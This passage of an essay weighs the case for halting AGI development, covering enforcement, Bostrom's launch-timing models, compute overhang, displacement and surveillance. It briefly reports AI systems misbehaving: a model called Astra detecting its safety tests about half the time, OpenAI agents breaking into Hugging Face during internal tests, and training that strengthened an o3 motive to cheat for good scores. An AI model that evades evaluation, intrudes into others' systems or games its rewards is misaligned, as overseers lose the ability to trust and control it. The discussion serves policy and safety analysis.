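The same article describes how the American Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that worried the officials. The episode shows that a determined government can stop a leading company, but that stopping only one achieves little.

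Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a hidden data centre that breaks the agreement. Export controls and sanctions might work against a small country, but the two states most capable of building a superintelligence are also nuclear powers with enormous economies. Their compliance would depend mainly on each knowing that if it resumed training, the other would too.

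Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-authored the hardwired pause proposal, thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but that it could change within months if AI attacks crippled important infrastructure. Disasters have produced treaties before, but waiting for a disaster would make a halt harder to enforce, because there would be more chips to find by then and anyone who cheated would have less work left to do, starting from better AI.

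## What would a delay cost, and what would it gain?

Even an enforceable halt would be a mistake if it did more harm than good. Many transhumanists think it would, because people would die waiting for a superintelligence that could have saved them. In his 2003 FAQ, Bostrom put deaths at 150,000 a day. He concluded that delaying life-extension technology by a week would mean a million avoidable premature deaths, and that anyone arguing for a ban or a moratorium should consider this carefully.

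About 170,000 people now die each day, or 1.2 million a week. Nobody disputes this figure, but delaying AGI by a week would lead to that many more deaths only if the AGI would have worked, stopped nearly every cause of death, and done so before any other technology could.

A failed launch would also kill people. Each percentage point of risk that a launch kills all 8.2 billion people adds 82 million expected deaths, about as many people as now die worldwide in 16 months. If we simply count the lives of people alive today, a 16-month delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by one percentage point. Including people who have not been born yet changes the result enormously.

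### Whose lives count?

On a person-affecting view, people should judge a choice only by how it affects those who exist or will exist regardless. On an impersonal view, they should also count the lives of those who will exist only because of that choice. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy. On a person-affecting view they have harmed nobody, but on an impersonal view the loss of that child's happiness counts against their decision.

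A person-affecting view typically leaves out almost all future people, because any large change in how people live affects who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which children they have. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that competing policies typically lead to entirely different sets of future people, so almost none of those people are better or worse off because of the choice. On a person-affecting view, human extinction is bad because it shortens the lives of people who already exist, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse.

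*Astronomical Waste* is mostly about the impersonal view. Bostrom estimates that the galaxies around ours contain about 10 trillion stars, each of which could support perhaps 10 billion people, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still concludes that avoiding extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one per cent of it is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, compared with the 16 months justified by counting only people alive today.

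Bostrom also recognized in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, he wrote, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important, but not more important than everything else. And if people now alive have even a small chance of extremely long lives, they need the technology to arrive before they die. Someone who holds this view then has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

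His FAQ from the same year recommends acting to minimise existential risk, but also warns that each week of delay means a million more deaths. These two pieces of advice conflict when a delay would reduce the risk.

### Launch now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out the person-affecting side in detail and leaves the impersonal side for later. Bostrom prefers to compare AGI to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies, and he replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

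His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

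(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the 1,400 years become 60 and the risk limit falls to about 33 per cent.

Bostrom adds that the limit on the risk of misalignment could be higher still, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But the model counts every failure as zero further years of life, and some failures could be worse than death. If a typical failure did as much harm as 1,400 good years of life would do good, the limit would be about 49 per cent.

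The model also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97 per cent of people, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 people so that three others could live for 1,400 years. When a reader raised this online, Bostrom replied that he had not meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. He said his later models include more of what matters, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

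### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so the next model asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. It uses these quantities:

- *m*₀, the yearly death rate before launch, is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- *m*₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone.
- *k* is the continuous rate at which that risk falls, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*kt*).

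If the launch comes after *t* years, a person alive today can expect this many more years of life:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by 1,400 years. To find the best moment, one sets the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero, and it turns out to be when the risk has fallen to

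*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

If the risk is already below *p*\*, people should launch at once. Suppose instead that it starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *k* about 0.105. Then *p*\* is about 19 per cent, and the wait is 9.4 years.

At the start, waiting a year lowers the risk from 50 to 45 per cent, and five percentage points of a 1,400-year life are worth 70 years. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year and lose their chance at such a life, an average loss of 19 years per person, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year lowers it by only one point, a gain of 14 years, while the average loss from deaths is more than 30 years, so by then people have already waited too long.

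| Launch after | Risk of extinction at launch | People alive today who have already died | Average years left to people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 50% | None | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 |
| 40 years | 0.7% | 63% | 537 |
| Never | None | Everyone, in time | 40 |

The person-affecting and impersonal views lead to different conclusions about when to launch. On average, people alive today do best with a launch that has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who also counts future generations would much rather wait 40 years, although most people now alive would be dead by then.

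But the model considerably overstates how many people die during a short wait. About 62 million people now die each year, or 0.76 per cent of the population, less than a third of the model's 2.5 per cent. A constant yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent gives people 40 more years on average, but it applies the same risk at every age, when in fact most people die old. With the actual rate in the formula, the best time to launch comes after about 20 years, when the risk is 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait goes from eight months to about 11 years. These new estimates are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the simplification makes an early launch look considerably better than it should.

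The best launch date also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate assumed in the model after a successful launch, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting another year. A person of around 80 in a rich country has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. The formula gives a limit of 32 per cent for that person, so they would want to launch much sooner.

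Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. The best date is therefore earlier if governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think they should. He rejects the objection that people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from more years, which would favour a later date. One of his reasons is that the extra years after a successful launch would be healthy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But a strong wish to stay alive is also a reason not to risk one's remaining years on an early launch.

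### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year now. A 1,400-year life is worth about 33 present years and a 40-year life about 18, so success makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe, when the choice is between building AGI now and never building it, falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

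Discounting usually favours a longer wait, because it reduces the value of a very long life much more than the value of the next few decades. But it can have the opposite effect if life after AGI would also be much better, since impatient people want the improvement to start soon. The appendices of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year:

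| Yearly discount rate | Life after AGI is as good as now | Life after AGI is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If life after AGI would be ten times as good, the wait at 3 per cent is 4.1 years. The wait never falls to zero, however good that life would be. With these figures, waiting is always better while the risk is above 34 per cent, because the chance of getting the better life rises faster than its value falls through deaths and impatience.

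Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and doubling their remaining years, even though the average number of years is the same if they refuse. He therefore counts each additional year as worth a little less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when life after AGI is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent.

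That estimate still describes a rather bold person. It implies that someone with 40 certain years left would accept an even chance of dying today if surviving meant living a little over 100 more years. Economists derive such estimates from choices about ordinary lifespans, so the estimates may not be a reliable guide to what anyone would risk for a life of 1,400 years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

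In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate and superintelligence can be launched at any time. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it has been built, they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

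In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, then 25 per cent for around a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for several years, and finally 2 per cent. The formula for *p*\* shows why such a burst favours a short pause:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait as long as the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 32% |
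| 2% | 54% |

During the burst of safety progress, waiting is worthwhile even if the risk is already quite low. Once progress slows to 5 per cent a year, further waiting harms existing people more than it helps them unless the risk is still above 32 per cent. The best pause therefore often starts when AGI exists and lasts some months or a few years. Because most of the safety gains come after AGI exists, reaching it sooner can be worthwhile. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

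He then adds safety tests and assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, with each value equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Instead of setting a launch date, developers should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

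The seven possible risks average 50 per cent. If researchers could run such tests immediately, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20 per cent and a failure would raise it to about 80. But real systems can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as OpenAI's Astra did about half the time. If a dangerous system detected half of its tests and always passed those, a pass would lower the estimate only to 40 per cent. Tests also help only if developers act on the results, as Bostrom says. OpenAI released Astra even though its test results were inconclusive.

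The safety windfall is the most important assumption in this part of the paper. It is plausible, and Amodei's case for studying current models rests on the same idea. But the plan also needs AGI to be safe enough to study before anyone has made it safe. In the model, the danger begins only at launch, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal tests. A company that has built AGI can also pause before launching it only if no competitor is trying to launch first. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, which leaves little time for one company to pause alone.

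The risk of death may also change during a slow approach to AGI. Bostrom thinks the period around its arrival could be more dangerous than the present, because nearly general AI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. A higher death rate would be a reason for a shorter pause once such systems exist, but also a reason to stop before they exist, which is what most advocates of a halt propose.

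### Other ways to stop people dying

Deaths from ageing count fully against a delay only if nothing except superintelligence can prevent them. Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments, or even confidence that they were coming, could make a much longer wait worthwhile. Suppose people became confident that such treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

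He also models a sudden fall in the death rate, to 1 in 1,400 a year, at the moment AGI becomes possible. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically, because impatience still favours an early launch. At 1.5 per cent, some become very long. If people neither discount the future nor expect AGI to make life better, they have no reason to launch until the risk stops falling.

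The paper doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, a surprising gap since their arrival could change the answer so much. In the online discussion, Bostrom wrote that progress on ageing had so far been slow, and that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as a further reason to pause late rather than early. But most of the proposed halts would let people keep using today's AI in medicine, and the more those systems can do, the fewer deaths a halt would cause.

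Cryonics is another possible answer for transhumanists, because people preserved until doctors could revive them would still benefit from a delayed superintelligence. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But almost nobody uses them, so cryonics can currently do little for the 170,000 people who die each day.

### What people want besides more years

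Bostrom compares developing AGI to surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and here the patient is everyone on Earth. Haggstrom, who wants most of the world's people to agree before the risk is taken, criticizes Bostrom's paper for never mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban. But he considers it shockingly elitist to work out what risk would be good for people without asking whether they want to take it.

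Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Haggstrom calls that paternalism and rejects it when the result may be everyone's death. He has not surveyed anyone, but very few people campaign for radical life extension, and its absence from election campaigns suggests that most voters give it far less weight than it has in the model.

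Haggstrom's other main objection is that the paper leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom did more than almost anyone to bring into the debate. Haggstrom thinks this gives Bostrom an excuse when critics call the conclusions reckless, since he can say he only calculated what follows from one moral view, while companies that want to hurry can cite the paper as support. Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

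Several readers made the related objection online that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to have good lives and want humanity to continue, so a person-affecting view that counts what people want would give some weight to preventing extinction. The paper concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people who want to protect their grandchildren would prefer a later launch and young people who want to save their grandparents would prefer an earlier one. This argument does not cover concern for people who have not been born.

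Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may deserve some weight alongside others. He thinks philosophers can usefully work out what each view implies. He pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, so the person-affecting view describes policy better than a view that counts all possible people equally. This is probably right, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Hardly any politician would be indifferent to the end of the human race, even if everyone alive could first live out a happy life.

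A little concern for future people makes a large difference in the model. In the case that starts at 50 per cent, the best date for people alive today gives them 910 more years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent. Near the best date, waiting a few more years reduces existing people's gain relatively little, while the risk keeps falling.

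### Which inputs reverse the result?

Even an impersonal view limits how long to wait, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the dangers it could protect people from. If a successful launch would end all other existential risks, and *b* is the yearly chance that one of them destroys humanity before the launch, the chance of survival is highest if people launch when the risk from launching has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *k*). This closely resembles the formula for *p*\*, but it uses the risk of humanity's destruction instead of an individual's risk of death.

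With *b* at 0.1 per cent and the risk of launching falling by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when that risk reaches about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a larger risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that lowers the risk from 40 to 15 per cent might lead a selfish developer to launch instead of waiting.

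Economists have found another reason why delay might be dangerous for humanity as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and become willing to sacrifice more for safety as they get richer. But their result is about speeding up all technology together, with exceptions for very bad policy and for acceleration that itself adds to the danger. A halt to AGI development would slow one technology, while medicine and safety research could continue.

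The table below changes one assumption at a time. The risk starts at 50 per cent in every row except the last. None of the cases includes discounting.

| Assumption | Risk at the best time to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, with the risk falling 10% a year | 19% | 9.4 years |
| The risk falls only 1% a year | 50% | None |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 20 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | 6% | 20 years |
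| People give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations | 6% | 20 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other existential risks total 1% a year | 9% | 17 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other existential risks total 0.1% a year | 1% | 38 years |
| The risk starts at 95% and falls 1% a year | 69% | 31 years |

Even the basic model supports a delay of about nine years, close to the ten years of the hardwired pause, for someone who thinks the risk is 50 per cent and that safety research can reduce it by a tenth each year. The model therefore supports rushing less than its best-known figure of 97 per cent suggests, although Bostrom would put much of the delay after AGI exists.

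*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not refute the most pessimistic people either. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, its model gives a best wait of 93 years. By then, about nine in ten of the people now alive would have died of other causes, so the result is close to advising that their lives never be risked on superintelligence. If the risk stayed at 95 per cent, the best wait would be for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore hold a person-affecting view and still want a halt that lasts for generations.

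When safety progress is slow and the starting risk is lower, small differences in how much people value the distant future can decide whether they should launch AGI at once or wait a generation. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, existing people do best to launch at once, because most of them would die before waiting did them much good. If they discount the future at 3 per cent, the best wait for the same risk is 29 years.

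No one has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, and a halt would change that rate. Researchers would have more time, and perhaps more colleagues from the companies that had stopped building stronger systems, but they would have no new systems to study. If research still reduced the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, a ten-year halt would lower a 50 per cent risk to 17 per cent. If the rate fell to 2 per cent, the same halt would leave a risk of 41 per cent. About the same number of people would die while waiting in either case.

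## Could a halt make matters worse?

The calculations above assume that a halt at worst wastes time. But Bostrom's timing paper, in a section called "Theory of second best", lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could increase the danger. For example, progress might jump when the halt ends, or dangerous work might move somewhere worse. Whoever enforces the halt might become too powerful, the halt might never end, or people might stop believing warnings.

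### Overhang

An overhang is unused computing power or ideas that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), observed that most proposals at the time would have stopped the training of stronger models but not the development of better chips. The computing power a given sum buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Developers could then use all of it at once, and researchers would have much less time to find and fix each new system's faults.

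Suppose the total power of the world's AI chips doubles every year and training efficiency triples, which is roughly its historical rate. Developers' effective computing power would then grow sixfold each year. The table shows how much they would have in reserve after a five-year halt.

| What stops for five years | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Combined growth | Normal progress held in reserve |
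|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 32 times | 243 times | 7,776 times | 5 years |
| Training runs and chip production | None | 243 times | 243 times | 3.1 years |
| Training runs, chip production and most research on algorithms | None | 7.6 times | 7.6 times | 1.1 years |

If developers needed six months to use up the reserve, AI would improve about ten times as fast as normal in the first case and about twice as fast in the last. Even in the first case, AI would only catch up with where it would have been without a halt, and safety researchers would have had five more years to prepare, so the danger comes from how fast AI would improve.

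Halting chip production may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this effect. In its main example, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 because computing power grows more slowly. METR's newer figures suggest such AI could arrive in 2027, so those dates look too late, but a chip shortage could still cause a delay. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computing power past innovations needed and concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some software advances may depend on larger training runs, which would limit how many could accumulate during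 a halt, though the evidence is weak.

The history of other technologies doesn't help much. Grace's group, AI Impacts, asked whether any had shown an overhang and concluded that they had not. A reader replied that most technologies are held back by the research itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) argues that a pause would slow several inputs at once, so ending the pause would not remove every bottleneck. In a comment on that post, a reader gives the example of a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips appear, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power.

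Catching up quickly might be safer in one respect. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses all human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Pausing for a year at the start lowers that chance by nearly five percentage points, even if the laboratory learns nothing about safety, because it resumes with more chips and so spends less time at the later, more dangerous stages. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous system already in use.

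These figures come from an invented scenario, and the result depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous however fast it happens. If rushed advances are much more dangerous, as Belrose believes, even an early pause could raise the risk.

An overhang does no harm while the halt lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that if the rules are stable and nobody can evade them, it doesn't matter what laboratories would do without them. The worst case is therefore a sudden breakdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that computing power would keep growing under this deal. It estimates that recursive self-improvement would go 25 times as fast as without the deal if the deal collapsed in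 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. At the higher speed, a process that would have lasted a year could be over in a day. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start recursive self-improvement.

Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the scenario, answers that governments should make the build-up reversible. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests giving each side a kill switch for the other's new chips, or putting new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone or starting a world war. Not making the chips would be simpler, but it would also prevent people from using them for other purposes.

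### What has happened since 2023

Belrose also expected a pause to damage alignment research by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought they could already align GPT-4 quite well, and that the theoretical work done before such models existed had achieved little. Later events partly support this. Researchers limited to GPT-4 could not have done the experiments on OpenAI's o3 or the studies of the 2026 break-ins, which needed models that could cheat and plan.

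Other parts of the argument have held up less well. Belrose thought that because training can adjust every part of a network, it would almost surely make any secret plan to harm people less likely. But the o3 experiment showed that training can strengthen an unwanted motive when acting on it earns good scores. Belrose also expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause interrupted it, but progress has sped up without one. People now have to compare the jump that might follow a halt with the acceleration already under way. Several proposals now also cover chips, which Belrose thought would be politically much harder to restrict than software.

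### Displacement

Work that a halt forbids in one place may continue elsewhere. Bostrom worries that it would go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. If the rules exempted national security, the work might move from companies to the military, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses, and the danger of an AI-assisted coup would be greater. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might intensify the race by convincing governments that AI is strategically vital.

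Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a transhumanist reply to the Statement on Superintelligence, relies heavily on this objection. It predicts that a Western ban would give China a monopoly, while North Korea, Iran, terrorists and criminals continued their work in secret, so that only outlaws would develop superintelligence. It argues that the only real protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one.

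This is a strong objection to a ban that covers only the West, but the statement does not call for that kind of ban. Criminal gangs also don't have the hundred thousand chips that a leading training run now takes, although they may not always need so many. And a good superintelligence can protect people only if somebody knows how to make one, which the halt is meant to give researchers time to work out.

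Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* likewise compares an American pause to unilateral disarmament. It reports that Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites. A halt can't recall such models, so defenders would still need good AI of their own. They could keep using existing systems under the proposals that permit it, but they would fall behind if attackers secretly kept improving theirs.

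A leader that halts slows its followers somewhat, because they have less to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a follower six months behind and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Both figures can be right only if about four fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's ideas. Nobody has measured that share, and a follower that did more of its own research would catch up sooner.

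Partial restraint can increase the overall risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world. The limit slows the leader mainly in the late stages, so the follower catches up when both have very dangerous systems.

An agreement between the two countries avoids this problem, but in Gan's model it weakens over time if chips keep accumulating. At the start, a country that cheats needs 12 months to reach the level at which the other has stopped. After two years it needs only 5.7 months, so the other side has less time to find out and respond. Closer monitoring can compensate until it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, which happens after about 19 months in the main example. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts for nearly 32 months, and if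 it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A halt on chips would stop the growth in computing power that weakens the agreement, so it would make cheating harder as well as reducing the overhang.

### Surveillance and the power to enforce

A government or international body strong enough to stop everyone from building AGI might abuse its power. Belrose thinks the institutions needed for a global pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely, and considers such a tyranny an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the dangers of a pause, but he made the strongest argument that people may one day need an institution that powerful.

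Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Banning the materials would have meant confiscating every battery or pane of glass, and a few people would have blown up cities anyway.

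His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy everything. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

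Bostrom argues that giving up all technological development would be almost impossible, and a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives would not help if one murderous person could cause a catastrophe. The remaining general remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings continuously, and officers would be ready to intervene. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

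Bostrom warns that surveillance like the collar could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. He also warns that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, there might be nowhere left to try anything better. He does not recommend the collar, and he gives no verdict on whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

How much surveillance a halt needs depends on how many people could break it. Only a few companies and states can now train the most capable AI, so the problem is mainly getting states to cooperate. Inspectors in data centres and chip factories would intrude on ordinary people hardly more than nuclear inspectors do. If a home computer could train AGI, AGI would be much more like the bomb made from glass and a battery, and a lasting ban might require something close to the collar. Scher and colleagues would refuse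 to go that far. A halt that lets algorithms and chips keep improving is therefore mild at first, but may later become either oppressive or useless.

The danger of tyranny also exists without a halt, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could have far more power than a chip inspectorate.

### A pause that never ends

Governments have extended temporary bans before. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors closed for three months but never restarted them, and it shut its last reactor in 2023. But some pauses do end. After the Asilomar conference, biologists resumed most of the experiments they had paused, and in 2017 the United States lifted a three-year pause on funding experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous.

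Bostrom suggests that a ban on superintelligence might last because people could balk each time a launch date arrived, as a swimmer who has decided to go in may still balk at the cold water. Even with consistent preferences, if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but an international body with wide discretion over timing would have no competitors. A ban could also become permanent if lifting it required proof that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, because researchers may never be able to provide that proof.

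This matters especially to transhumanists because a permanent ban might be an existential catastrophe by their definition, which includes permanently losing most of humanity's potential. It might not be that bad, since people could still pursue longer lives and greater abilities through biology. But suppose it were as bad as extinction. If launching superintelligence now carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and launching after a halt carried a 20 per cent risk, the halt would be worthwhile on the impersonal view if the chance of it becoming permanent was below 37.5 per cent. At 37.5 per cent, the chance of a good outcome with a halt is 0.625 × 0.8, or 50 per cent, the same as for launching now.

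On a person-affecting view, a century-long ban would be about as bad as a permanent one. Someone who counts future generations can hope that a later government will lift the ban, whereas extinction is irreversible.

Some transhumanists reject the comparison. The Mindplex essay describes creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's cosmic destiny and duty, much as Moravec did, and its author therefore opposes any ban. The author hopes that ordinary people will still matter afterwards, but says "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide". A better-designed halt wouldn't answer this objection, because the author objects to stopping at all. The argument convinces only people who already share this sense of duty, and it doesn't explain why the duty requires people to create such beings before they know how to do it well.

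Bostrom points out that any halt would also leave people exposed to other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including the misuse of existing AI. But more advanced AI might instead have increased those dangers if it helped attackers before it helped defenders.

### Warnings that come too early

If governments halt AI development before AI is dangerous, people may decide that the halt was pointless and refuse to stop again when it matters. Bostrom adds that warnings can lose credibility even if nobody acts on them, because people notice when no catastrophe follows. A campaign for a halt may also make AI a partisan issue, drive a few supporters to violence, or lead companies to unite against it and marginalise their own safety researchers.

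The open letter of March 2023 is a partial test, since nobody paused and no catastrophe followed. In 2025 the Mindplex essay cited this in dismissing the Statement on Superintelligence, though mainly as evidence that petitions don't work. But in 2026 the heads of several leading companies agreed that AI should slow down, and thousands of AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to make that possible. If the early warning did any damage, AI's behaviour since seems to have outweighed it, at least among people working in the field.

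A real halt that achieves nothing would be more dangerous, but nobody has tried one. Amodei thought in 2023 that the models of the time could teach researchers little about serious misalignment, so a pause that year might have achieved nothing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) explains how such a halt could leave people worse off. Governments would have used up the political will for a pause and any lead over their rivals, and there might be more chips in the world when it ended. According to the post, a simple slowdown is still probably better than none, but much less valuable than a well-managed one.

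Waiting for clear evidence is dangerous too. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades, while the time between a danger becoming obvious and the last chance to prevent it could be very short. Some people may still be able to deny the danger when it is already too late. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. A halt that comes too early wastes time and trust, but that is easier to recover from than a halt that comes too late.

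### Which objections apply to every halt?

Better design could answer some of these objections almost completely and others hardly at all.

| Objection | Does it apply to every halt? | What design can change |
|---|---|---|
| People miss the benefits of AGI and stay exposed to other dangers | Yes | A shorter halt, and continued use of existing AI |
| People have a duty to create superintelligence | Yes | Nothing |
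| Researchers have no stronger systems to study | Yes | A later start |
| Chips accumulate | No | Halting chip production, or making new chips easy to destroy |
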